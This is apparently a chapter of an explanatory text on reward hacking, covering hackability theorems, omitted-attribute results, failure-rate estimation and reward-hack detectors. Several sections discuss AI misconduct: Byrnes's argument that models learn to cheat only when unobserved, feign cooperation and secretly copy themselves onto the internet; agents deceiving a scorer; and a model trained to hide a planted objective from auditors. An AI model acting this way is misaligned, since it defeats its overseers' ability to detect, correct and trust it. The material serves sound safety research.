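Randomness can make a reward reverse the owner's preferences, as with the robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the owner, and the reward is one point per room. If the robot cleans the same rooms on every visit, the reward never reverses the owner's preferences. But the robot could also pick 5 visits out of 12 at random, clean the whole house on those, and do nothing on the rest. Its average reward is then 3 × 5/12 = 1.25, and its average value to the owner is 6 × 5/12 = 2.5. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a reward of 1 and is worth 3. The unreliable robot gets the higher reward, but the owner would prefer the one that always cleans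 the kitchen.

The same method works against any reward that isn't trivial or equivalent. Cleaning the kitchen gives the owner half of the highest possible value (3 out of 6) but earns only a third of the highest reward (1 out of 3). A robot that cleans the whole house more than a third but less than half of the time therefore earns more reward than the kitchen policy but gives the owner less value. This is impossible only if every policy earns the same share of the highest reward as of the highest value, in which case reward and value rank all policies identically.

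The recipe relies on linearity. A policy's total reward is a sum over every situation and action:

total reward = the sum of (reward for the action × the average number of times the policy takes it in that situation).

The target has the same form with different weights. On both scales, a policy that mixes two others therefore gets an average of their totals in the same proportions as the mix.

Many trained policies choose at random at every step, with fixed probabilities for each situation, rather than choosing once at the start and sticking to it. In a hallway, an agent that tosses a coin once and then always goes left or always goes right will reach one end, while an agent that tosses the coin at every step wanders about. Skalse and colleagues needed a further argument for policies that choose at every step. They prove that if such a policy has some chance of taking every available action,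 small changes to its probabilities can adjust how often it takes each action, in any combination. Because both reward totals are weighted sums of these frequencies, some adjustment will raise one total and lower the other unless the two sets of weights rank policies the same way.

A reward can rise while the target falls even when their weights nearly match. Suppose the target gives 3 points per kitchen cleaned and 2 per bedroom, while the reward gives 2.9 and 2. A robot that cleans 40 fewer kitchens and 59 more bedrooms raises its reward by 2 (118 − 116) and lowers the target by 2 (118 − 120). A more accurate reward allows fewer of these harmful swaps, but it still allows some.

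The theorem still applies if training only produces fairly good policies, or ones that hardly ever act at random. It covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and the set of all policies that are nearly but not entirely deterministic.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) rederives the theorem in a form that also covers systems trained in a simulation. Even if the reward is exactly right, a simulator that differs from the real world will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies correctly or all of them equally. So a perfect reward would not have been enough to stop the hide-and-seek players from exploiting the simulated physics.

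### When the set of policies is small

The theorem has an exception when a system can follow only a finite number of policies. In that case, a designer can nearly always find a reward that differs from the target and is still safe. Skalse and colleagues prove this by starting with the target's weights and changing them gradually, stopping when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The reward of one point per room is safe in this way for a robot that never acts at random, because it gives equal scores to some policies that the owner ranks differently but doesn't reverse any of the owner's preferences.

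*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* fixes a gap in the proof. The exception fails if the policies' action counts all lie on a single line, for example when the policies differ only in how much they do of the same thing. A reward can then only rank the policies in one order, in the opposite order or all equal, so the first tie makes them all equal and the reward trivial.

Even with few policies, designers have little room to simplify. Skalse and colleagues analyzed an environment with two situations and two actions, where a system that never acts at random has four possible policies. There are 24 ways to rank four policies without ties, but a reward can produce only 12 of them. For each of these 12, the designer can treat one particular pair of policies as equal, but treating any other pair as equal makes all four equal.

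The exception seems to be of little use for language models, which normally pick their words at random and whose training adjusts the probabilities gradually. A narrower guarantee may be more practical. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two policies, the best one under a repaired reward and a reference policy. Under the paper's assumptions, the first is never worse than the second by the true standard, so fully training on the repaired reward won't leave its owners worse off than with the reference policy. The repaired reward therefore cannot misrank these two policies, but it may still misrank any other pair.

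### What a hackable reward leaves open

Finding that a reward is hackable doesn't show how much the owner could lose. A reversal may lose 2 points out of thousands, as with the kitchens and bedrooms, or it may lose everything. The loss is limited if the reward is accurate on every possible step. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the reward is never more than 0.01 points off on any step. The total is then off by at most 1 point for any policy, so a switch that raises the reward can lower the target by at most 2 points. A low average error doesn't guarantee this limit, because it can include a rare but disastrous error.

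Errors in a simulator can grow faster than this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step and gives an upper limit on the size of the reversals that a faulty simulator can cause. The limit becomes a hundred times as large when a system looks ten times as far ahead. If the simulator's predictions are off by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step, the limit is 0.1 out of a possible 10 points for a system that looks about 10 steps ahead, and 10 out of a possible 100 points for one that looks 100 steps ahead.

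The theorem also does not show that training will find a harmful switch. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards in several environments. Reward hacking occurred in 5 of 9 cases, although the theorem suggests that all 9 rewards were hackable.

The definition also counts many harmless reversals, because it treats both directions alike. A robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which its owner would much prefer but which would earn less reward. That makes the reward hackable, but nobody would blame the reward for failing to produce such a robot. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple behaviour that is good for the owner but earns little reward. A robot may learn it early in training, which would lead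 people to trust the reward, and then abandon it as training continues.

They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them only to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before anyone relies on it. The advice also applies to rewards computed by formulas or test suites, because the theorem concerns only the numbers a reward assigns. The theorem doesn't involve overseers, so it gives no reason to think that people would fail to recognise the policies a reward overrates.

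### Whatever the reward leaves out

The hackability theorem applies to every reward but doesn't predict what training will do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) predicts much more, but only for rewards that correctly represent some of what people value and omit the rest.

In their model, a person values several attributes and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The reward counts only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

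Suppose the robot has to split 90 units of some resource among three attributes, a, b and c, and the target is √a + √b + √c. Because of the square roots, each extra unit given to an attribute is worth less than the last. The best policy is an equal split, which scores 3 × √30 ≈ 16.4. The table shows the result when the robot fully optimises a reward that counts only some of the attributes.

| Attributes in the reward | a | b | c | Target |
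|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 90 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| a and b | 45 | 45 | 0 | 13.4 |
| a, b and c | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16.4 |

A designer who starts with the first reward will notice that b and c have disappeared. Adding b to the reward raises the target from 9.5 to 13.4, but c, which the reward still omits, stays at zero.

An owner who compares only the two rewards may also overlook the option of not using the robot. If the units were split 10, 30 and 50 before anyone switched the robot on, the target was already 15.7. The patched reward is better than the original, but both leave the owner worse off than having no robot.

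Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, provided the robot's changes eventually settle down. If any of c were left, the robot could convert a little of it into a or b and get more reward, so it would not have finished optimising. This holds for any optimisation method, even if the reward only slightly undervalues what it omits.

Adding more attributes makes the average result look better. If the 90 units went to ten attributes instead of three, optimizing a reward that counted only nine of them would achieve 28.5 out of a possible 30, or 95%, but the tenth would still be at zero. How much that matters depends on the attribute. Owners might hardly notice the loss of a decoration, but the loss of clean water would be a disaster, and the square root would be the wrong formula for its value.

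A second theorem gives the two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that extreme changes to the world in any direction are either impossible or bad. This is true, for example, if each extra unit of any attribute is worth less than the last but is no easier to get. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh every gain. The square-root example does not meet the second condition, because c cannot drop below zero and the target cannot drop below 9.5.

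If the target uses natural logarithms instead of square roots, it falls without limit as any one quantity approaches zero. The best split scores 3 × ln 30 = 10.2. If the reward counts only a and b, and the robot can reduce c to a thousandth of a unit, the target falls to 0.7. If the robot can reduce c to a millionth of a unit, the target falls to −6.2.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. In the model, the total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

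### Updating the reward in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In one, the robot would leave every attribute omitted from the reward exactly as it found it, so any gain in reward would be a real gain. They consider this hard to build because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Their other remedy is to have the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new reward or switch it off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because a sufficiently wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of c for a tiny gain in a before the first update. The safest choice would therefore be to switch it off at once.

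Updates lead to guaranteed improvement under four conditions:

- The robot doesn't waste resources, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to increase one in the reward.
- The reward always counts the attributes that currently matter most, meaning those where an extra unit of resources would add the most value.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.
- The person can still change the reward or switch the robot off.

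If there are 10 units of attribute a, 30 of b and 50 of a third, a person who can name only one attribute should name a, because it is the scarcest. If the robot moves 5 units from b to a, the target rises from 15.7 to 15.9, and moving another 5 raises it to 16.0. There are now 20 units each of a and b, so neither matters more than the other and the guarantee ends. Taking more from b would lower the target.

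Combining the remedies works better still. The person names the places where an extra unit is most and least valuable, here a and c. The robot evens these out at 30 each and holds everything else constant, which brings the target to 16.4, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this step always leads to the best outcome.

Their result supports the repair loop only when the repairs come early enough. It also depends on the owner seeing the state of the world correctly and knowing which attributes currently matter most. An owner who sees c falling can add it to the reward, so updates can deal with unlisted failures. But if the owner mistakes the loss of c for an improvement, as with the scrap of paper that had a phone number on it, the updates will not restore c.

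### Learning not to get caught

These models do not include an overseer whom the system might deceive. Steven Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) focuses on such deception. He calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on what a system visibly does and on the state of the world. This definition covers formulas, test suites and reward models that score a model's text, and therefore nearly every reward in use.

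Byrnes argues that such a reward cannot distinguish between punishing a system for stealing and punishing it for getting caught. A system learns a rule partly by breaking it and losing reward, and no overseer notices every violation. Training therefore usually reinforces "follow the rules", but it always reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them". He expects a capable system to end up with the second motive.

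Suppose a system earns 1 point for each task it does honestly, 2 if it cheats unnoticed and −10 if someone catches it cheating. Overseers would miss cheating on 10 out of 100 tasks.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always work honestly | 100 |
| Always cheat | −880 |
| Cheat only on the 10 tasks where overseers would miss it | 110 |

Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would not affect the last policy, because it is never penalized. If overseers missed only one task, it would still earn 101 points. But this policy needs to know in advance which tasks are safe to cheat on. A system that can only estimate the chance of being caught gains from cheating when that chance is below 1/12, or about 8%. With a penalty of 100 points, the threshold falls to about 1%.

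Byrnes is mainly concerned about what a system would learn from getting away with small things. He expects it to become willing to do much worse things, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet so that the copy could gather money and power, if it were confident of success. The copy would be useful for almost any goal, because it could buy computers, run experiments or break back into the laboratory. In the meantime, the system would pretend to cooperate, which he calls scheming.

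One natural response is to set traps that seem to let a system misbehave unobserved, and to penalise it when it does. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts that they would remove the motive. Likewise, a prisoner who is caught and punished for several escape attempts learns which ones fail, but he still wants to be free and will leave if the guards disappear.

Another response is that training will favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that systems already learn rules with exceptions when the exceptions increase reward, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. The vase-breaking robot had the same problem, since "never break a vase that anyone will miss" was also consistent with all the patches.

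### Is a learned reward worse?

Byrnes thinks a reward model trained on people's labels is "probably even worse" than direct human judgement. If a system can fool a person, it can fool a model trained on that person's verdicts. Such models also give strange scores to unfamiliar inputs, and training will find those inputs. Engineers could penalise anything unfamiliar, but this would also discourage the new ideas they want from a capable system.

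The policy that put "galactic" in almost every story supports the claim about strange scores. The comparison with programs is less clear, because flattery doesn't work on a program, but a program may check so little that a system can get a high reward without deception. Byrnes applies his main argument to both coded and learned rewards, so he sees only a difference of degree between them.

He also exempts most of today's RLHF from his prediction, because language models get most of their abilities from their earlier training on text and engineers limit how far RLHF can change them. He expects excessive RLHF to produce harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over, rather than plans for a takeover. He is more worried about program-checked rewards, because models trained on them were already lying and cheating when he wrote. But he didn't count the obvious lies of OpenAI's o3 as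 scheming, since developers know how to train away behaviour they can easily see.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later came closer to what he describes, because they tried to deceive the scorer. But they wrote about this openly in their reasoning, and a system that had learned to hide its motives presumably would not.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking. He believes that evolution gave people such a reward. Someone who finds a wallet in an empty street may feel guilty at the idea of keeping it, even though nobody would know. On his account, the brain can crudely read some of its own thoughts and produces pleasure or discomfort in response. Such a reward could penalise a plan to cheat even if nobody would have noticed the cheating.

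Nobody yet knows how to build this, and Byrnes says his essay doesn't explain exactly how his pessimistic argument would fail for such rewards. A reward can depend on a system's thoughts and still not solve the problem. Curiosity, which rewards a system for encountering something new, also depends on its internal state, but he thinks it makes the problem harder.

A commenter made the more basic objection that a reward based on a system's thoughts will sometimes misinterpret them, so the system could learn to produce whatever internal activity is classified as sincere. Byrnes partly agreed. The results so far are mixed. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their misleading model did little better than guessing, but the one that Beigi and colleagues trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits on other kinds.

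### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Byrnes's conclusion was too strong. In the comments, he pointed out that a reward depends on what a system did over some limited period, so training will favour a secret bid for power only if it pays off within that period. The period is currently short, and he asked whether Byrnes expected it to grow a lot. Byrnes also had a secondary worry that a system meant to have only short-term aims might end up with long-term ones by accident. Shah agreed that it might, but said that if this was the main argument, the conclusion should be more like "this might happen" than "this is doomed".

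Byrnes agreed about the secondary worry. He set program-checked rewards aside when discussing the length of the period, because he thought he had made weaker claims about them. He said the period covered by past rewards doesn't limit how far ahead the planning systems he has in mind plan. His example was his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan but has never experienced a reward that took 30 years to arrive. Another commenter expected the period to grow anyway, because many of the most valuable tasks take a long time and are hard to divide into short ones.

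Byrnes had argued that AI systems that help people oversee training would never be perfect. Shah also objected to this, replying that these assistants only need to be good enough that the system in training can't systematically exploit them. He complained that the argument assumed the misbehaving system was perfectly capable while every helpful system was flawed. Byrnes had also worried that the assistants themselves would be scheming. Shah suggested starting with people, who are not scheming against themselves, and using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the training of the next.

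The example with 100 tasks shows why so much depends on whether overseers' mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn. If the system can tell exactly when overseers will miss its cheating, it will learn to cheat whenever there is a gap in their attention. If it can't, cheating won't increase its expected reward, even if overseers miss one case in a hundred at random. The mistakes did follow a learnable pattern in the cases of the robot hand and the hurried judges.

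Byrnes revised parts of his essay in response and conceded that assistants might keep a system from drifting too far towards scheming. He maintained his narrower claim about what a system would want to do if it were certain of getting away with it. Similarly, a small child who enjoys climbing a play structure may sincerely want to go to space. Adults can easily stop the child from going, but would find it almost impossible to stop the child from wanting to.

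Evidence from current models is mixed on whether a model that succeeds at small cheats will come to pursue larger aims. Models that learned to tamper with a number puzzle's test also began to cheat on programming exercises, but penalizing the tampering reduced the cheating on those exercises too.

### Information that designers don't have

The AI researcher who traced the Hugging Face break-in to a scorer that treated stolen and honest flags alike also argued in August 2026 that people can't build a reward of any form that entirely prevents unwanted behaviour. In the researcher's view, training is working as designed when it finds the behaviour with the highest reward, and people object only because they dislike that behaviour. To prevent all such behaviour, they would have to assign the right value to every situation the system could reach, including edge cases that differ only slightly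 from acceptable ones, and they don't have the information to do that.

If 30 yes-or-no facts are relevant to whether an action is acceptable, there are about a billion possible combinations. A million human labels would cover about one in a thousand of these, and the reward's accuracy on the rest would depend on how well it generalised from the labels. Adding a monitor that reads the model's reasoning doesn't remove the problem, because the monitor's verdicts become part of the reward and can also be wrong.

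Economists have studied a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that people who write contracts routinely lack information about the future, so they leave some terms open and plan to renegotiate once they know more. The paper recommends that AI researchers likewise accept that no reward will be perfect and design for the flaws that will remain.

An obvious improvement is to train the reward model against the policy, so that it gets better at detecting exploits as the policy gets better at finding them. The researcher expects this to help for a while, because checking work is often easier than doing it. But the policy can make unlimited attempts and receive a score for each, while the reward model eventually needs people to label the ambiguous ones. People can label only so many, and sometimes even they will have no good answer about whether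 an attempt was a clever shortcut or a hack.

Another approach is to account for uncertainty about which reward is correct. Suppose the designers think there is a 90% chance that one reward is correct and a 10% chance that another is. An action worth 10 points under the first and −100 under the second has an average value of −1, so a system that considered both would instead choose an action worth 9 under either. Current training treats the first reward as certain, so the system picks the risky action. However, somebody still has to decide which rewards to consider and how likely each one is, and those decisions require the same missing information. The researcher acknowledges that such methods have so far been disappointing in practice.

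The argument is convincing about what designers can write down in advance, but it proves less about what overseers can recognise later. People usually know when someone has ruined a dinner, even though they can't list every way to ruin one. The argument also doesn't settle how much of human judgement a system can learn from a limited number of labels, which Yudkowsky and Armstrong had also left open.

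### How much optimisation each conclusion requires

The hackability theorem requires no optimisation. It holds for the rewards engineers use today, at least to the extent that their systems resemble its finite model, but it proves only that harmful switches exist.

The omitted-attributes result holds only if optimisation runs to the end. In the 90-unit example, suppose a, b and c start at 10, 30 and 50, the reward counts only a, and the robot takes equally from b and c until b runs out.

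| Units moved to a | a | b | c | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 16.3 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 15.7 |
| 60 | 70 | 0 | 20 | 12.8 |
| 80 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

The first 20 units help the owner, the next 20 cancel the gain, and any more leave the owner worse off than at the start. The same rise and fall appeared when researchers trained language models for longer and longer on a reward model. Engineers who stop early enough can benefit from a reward that would be ruinous if optimized indefinitely, but they need a measure other than the reward to decide when to stop.

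Byrnes's argument also works without unlimited optimisation, but it requires a system that can predict when overseers will miss something and training strong enough to turn that ability into a motive. Neither he nor Shah thinks ordinary RLHF meets those conditions.

Designers already lack the information to write a perfect reward, but the claim that patching must eventually fail assumes that training keeps getting stronger while the supply of human judgement does not keep up. The researcher who makes this claim thinks that the limit may be far away and that current training falls well short of what people could achieve with the knowledge they have. One suggested repair is to let an agent report that its task is impossible and have a separate checker confirm the report. An agent missing a necessary file could then say so and stop, and engineers would learn of the problem.

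## Searching for unlisted failures and guarding against them

An agent that reports an impossible task does part of its overseers' work. Most failures come without a report, so overseers have to estimate how many remain, search for them, or guard against them without knowing what they are. Estimating and searching work only for unlisted failures that a person or program can recognise. Making the system cautious or giving its overseers more help can sometimes deal with failures that neither would otherwise recognise.

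### What a clean test rules out

Suppose engineers check 10,000 of a system's answers and find nothing wrong. If the system fails at rate p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the engineers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n answers with no failures, the bound is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

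A popular chatbot could reach ten million uses very quickly, and a system that fails 3 times in 10,000 would fail 3,000 times in that many uses. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses, the engineers would need 30 million answers without a failure.

A drug may still cause a side effect that no patient in a trial suffered, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Drug researchers use the rule of three to estimate the highest risk that is still plausible. The rule assumes that the sample resembles later use. A trial of healthy adults is weak evidence of how a drug affects frail patients, just as a test on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how a model behaves when users try to make it misbehave.

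Engineers can learn more from the same number of prompts by estimating the probability that each one produces a particular bad behaviour, even if it never did so in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of ten million prompts would have about a one-in-ten chance.

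Their forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. But engineers have to name a behaviour before they can estimate its probability, so the method cannot predict kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating how many failures will be of a new kind

A different calculation, the Good-Turing estimate, allows for kinds of failure that nobody has named yet. Suppose engineers have sorted 500 recorded failures into kinds, and 40 of the kinds appear exactly once. The estimate is then that 40/500, or 8%, of further failures will be of a new kind.

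The reason is that 40 of the 500 records are the only ones of their kind. If the engineers had seen every record except one picked at random, the chance that the missing record was of a kind new to them would be 40 in 500. The next failure should be about as likely to be of a new kind. The engineers can make this estimate without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

Ecologists use the same estimate for the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a new species. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to look for errors in software. A "species" can be any kind of behaviour the tester can tell apart from others. The method works even when no error has appeared. A first error would be a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes one can't be higher than the chance that it shows anything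 new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how testers can project this chance forward to judge whether a longer test would be worth running.

For a trained system, the estimate holds only until the next repair. When engineers patch the common failures and train again, they get a different policy, whose failures may occur in different proportions. The counsellor model trained on a corrected reward had several bad behaviours with no counterpart on the first list, and no one could have estimated their frequency from records of the first policy.

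### Failures that never enter the count

Both calculations start from failures that somebody recorded. Böhme's bound covers only errors that the fuzzer's inputs could expose. An AI system's overseers face a further limit, because they can look at a failure in the sample and still record it as a success.

If a checker recognises only a fraction d of the failures in a sample, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean checks rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d).

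| Share of failures the checker recognises | Upper bound after 10,000 clean checks | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 300,000 |
| None | No bound | Any number |

Engineers can estimate d by planting failures in the sample and counting how many the checker finds. But they can plant only failures they recognise, so the estimate leaves out the unrecognised failures that worry them most.

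Medical researchers have a similar difficulty. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) report that researchers find substantially more side effects when they actively monitor patients or use a checklist than when they wait for complaints. They advise reviewers to check how rigorously the researchers in each study looked for harm. A low figure may mean that a treatment is safe or that researchers asked patients little about side effects.

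Using two reviewers seems to be a way around this, because the overlap between their findings lets us estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists call this method capture-recapture. If one reviewer finds 60 failures, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, then the second found half of the failures the first one found. The second probably also found about half of all the failures, so there should be about 100 in total.

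This works if every failure is equally easy to find. In the earlier system with 100 failures, a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing each of 80 failures and only a 1% chance of noticing each of the other 20. Each reviewer would find about 40, and both would find about 20 of the same ones. The estimate would be 81, almost exactly the number of easy failures. *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) gives differences in how easily individual animals are detected as a common reason why researchers underestimate animal populations.

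A better formula can't fully solve this problem. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, consider an estimate in which each animal caught also stands for similar animals that escaped. An animal with a 50% chance of capture counts as two, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. Catching or missing one such elusive animal therefore changes the total by 100. An animal with no chance of capture adds nothing to the estimate. The paper also shows that populations with very different numbers of elusive members can fit the same records equally well.

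They recommend estimating only the observable population, meaning the members whose chance of being seen is above some chosen level. For the system with 100 failures, the two reviewers could reasonably report "about 80 failures that a reviewer has at least a 5% chance of noticing", but they would have no basis for reporting "about 80 failures" without that qualification.

### Searching with the reward model itself

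Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare failures, and a search aimed at a system's weak points can find many more. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model's own scores to guide this search, looking for clearly good answers that score low and clearly bad answers that score high.

To find good answers with low scores, the researchers start with a language model trained to write answers people prefer. At each step the model proposes several likely next words, and the search favours the one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. Because the language model proposes only words that fit a good answer, the finished answer should still be good. To find bad answers with high scores, the researchers train a second language model on the same preferences with the labels reversed, and favour the words that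 raise the score.

They did this for the 5% of training examples that they expected to influence the reward model most. Whenever a new version of a good answer scored below the bad answer it was paired with, or a new bad answer scored above the good one, they added the pair to the training data with the correct label. They then retrained the reward model.

The repaired reward model did better on average on four changes it had not been trained on, such as padding an answer or misspelling its harmful words, but slightly worse on one of them, putting harmful words in capitals. On unchanged answers, its accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset has 512 test examples, so these drops amount to about three and nine more mistakes, which could easily be chance.

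This search needs no list of suspected biases. Pathmanathan and Huang compared it with methods that changed answers at random or asked a language model to vary particular attributes. Those methods found bad answers that scored high, but rarely found good answers that scored low. The researchers acknowledge that their search finds examples without explaining them and may never be able to generate every possible failure.

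Its labels also come from people's earlier preferences, and no one looked at the new answers before they went into the training data. The method assumes that a model trained on people's preferences writes good answers and that a model trained on the reverse writes bad ones. If the people who supplied the preferences had mistaken invented statistics for evidence, the first model would tend to write invented statistics, and the search would flag a low score for them as an error to repair. The search can find answers where the reward model's scores conflict with its judges' preferences, but not answers where both are wrong.

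Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate a different part of the work, finding what a model's errors have in common. A language model reads examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short computer test, such as whether a text contains the word "never". The program keeps a pattern if it is linked to one of the labels in two separate parts of the data. It then edits the pattern out of some texts without changing their meaning, to check whether the tested model's verdict changes.

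The last step matters because a model doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its training data. In a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, "never" often appears in the contradictions. One trained model relied on nine of the ten patterns the program tested, and another on six. The program also rediscovered two biases that people had found by hand. For reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava have so far tried only the first steps. They found suspicious patterns in preference data but didn't test whether a reward model uses them.

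A pattern counts as a shortcut here if the model follows it even when the correct label contradicts it. Identifying a shortcut therefore requires correct labels on those examples. If every confident answer were labeled good, including the wrong ones, no example would show that confidence was misleading.

### Detectors on unfamiliar material

Once engineers have many examples of reward hacking, they can train a detector on them. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a detector recognises hacks unlike those examples. They combined eleven public datasets of hacks and honest work, and used six of them, with about 5,000 test cases, in their main experiments. The hacks included writing the expected outputs into a program and replacing a test with one that always passes.

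Language models did well at this without special training. The best one gave a random hack a higher suspicion score than a random honest case 96% of the time. However, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and missed many more of the hacks, on two datasets of long tasks with tools, which most resemble the work of today's agents. These datasets also differ from the rest in length, format and the kinds of hack they contain, so the cause is uncertain.

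Even a good detector raises many false alarms when most work is honest. One of the two best models with complete results wrongly flagged 2.2% of the honest cases. At that rate, a company that checked a million honest runs would have to investigate about 22,000 false alarms.

The researchers then trained a small model as a detector six times, each time leaving out one dataset and testing the detector on it. The figures show how often the detector scored a random hack higher than a random honest case, so guessing would give 50%.

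| Dataset left out of training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown number puzzles | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Hacks on code and literary questions | 74.5% | 98.4% |
| Prompts that invite deceptive shortcuts | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| METR's records of agents at work | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Coding agents in simulated projects | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Tasks that state a flawed measure | 86.9% | 72.9% |

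Training improved the detector on five of the six unfamiliar datasets, so a detector can learn something general about hacking. But training made it much worse on the sixth, and an engineer could not have predicted this from the other five. The detector also became much more confident in some of its mistakes.

Detectors did not transfer between answer formats. A detector trained on free-form answers scored 99.7% on other free-form answers but 44.5% on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. The results were nearly the same in reverse for a detector trained on multiple-choice questions. These training experiments used only one small model, and a larger one might transfer better.

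A detector that works on unfamiliar material can find unlisted failures, including kinds that nobody had in mind when training it. But a person or a rule had already identified every hack labelled in the benchmark. If a dataset contained a hack that its makers mistook for legitimate work, a detector that flagged it would have been marked wrong. The benchmark therefore can't show whether detectors can find failures that people miss.

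### Looking for a planted objective

Auditors can look for the reason behind a model's behaviour as well as for individual failures. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how well auditors do this by giving a language model a hidden objective and asking teams to find it.

The organisers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit most of these preferences, for example by adding chocolate even to dishes where chocolate didn't belong. Afterwards the model also exploited preferences it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a set of separate habits. The organisers also trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

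Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and examined features of the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer does, and didn't find the objective.

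We can't tell from the game which kind of access mattered more, because there were only four teams and one of them had neither kind. Searching the training data may also work less well outside the game, because the planted objective came from documents that described it in plain words, and an objective that arises by accident might not be described anywhere in the data.

The result is still encouraging for detecting failures that look harmless one at a time. A user who gets an unexpected recipe for chocolate risotto might dismiss it as a bad suggestion. A team that knows the model does such things to score well with a reward model can see what the recipe has in common with dozens of other oddities. Access to the data and the model's workings can therefore help auditors recognise failures that users wouldn't. But auditors also have to understand the objective they find, and the organisers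 had chosen one that people can explain in a sentence.

### A robot that treats its reward as a clue

Counting and searching leave the reward unchanged until somebody finds a fault. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should expect faults in its reward from the start. Their method, inverse reward design, treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Armstrong's robot, which learned from its owners' patches, used similar reasoning.

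The robot considers many candidates for the true reward, the one that would fully capture the target. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand. For the middle term, the method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

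P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V).

Here V is the average true reward a robot earns in the training environment when it follows the written reward, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The designer might write any reward when β is zero, but almost always writes the one that works best when β is high.

Suppose the training map offers a 10-metre path and a 6-metre shortcut across a lawn, and the designer's reward sends the robot along the path. One candidate for the true reward deducts 1 point per metre of path and 3 per metre of lawn, so the path scores −10 and the shortcut −18. The other deducts 1 point per metre on either surface, so the path scores −10 and the shortcut −6. For simplicity, assume the designer could have written only two rewards, one for each route. With β at 0.5, a designer who wants to protect the lawn would choose the path reward with probability e⁻⁵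 / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹), or 98%. A designer who doesn't care about the lawn would choose it with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 12%. If both candidates seemed equally likely at first, the robot is now 89% sure that the designer wants to protect the lawn.

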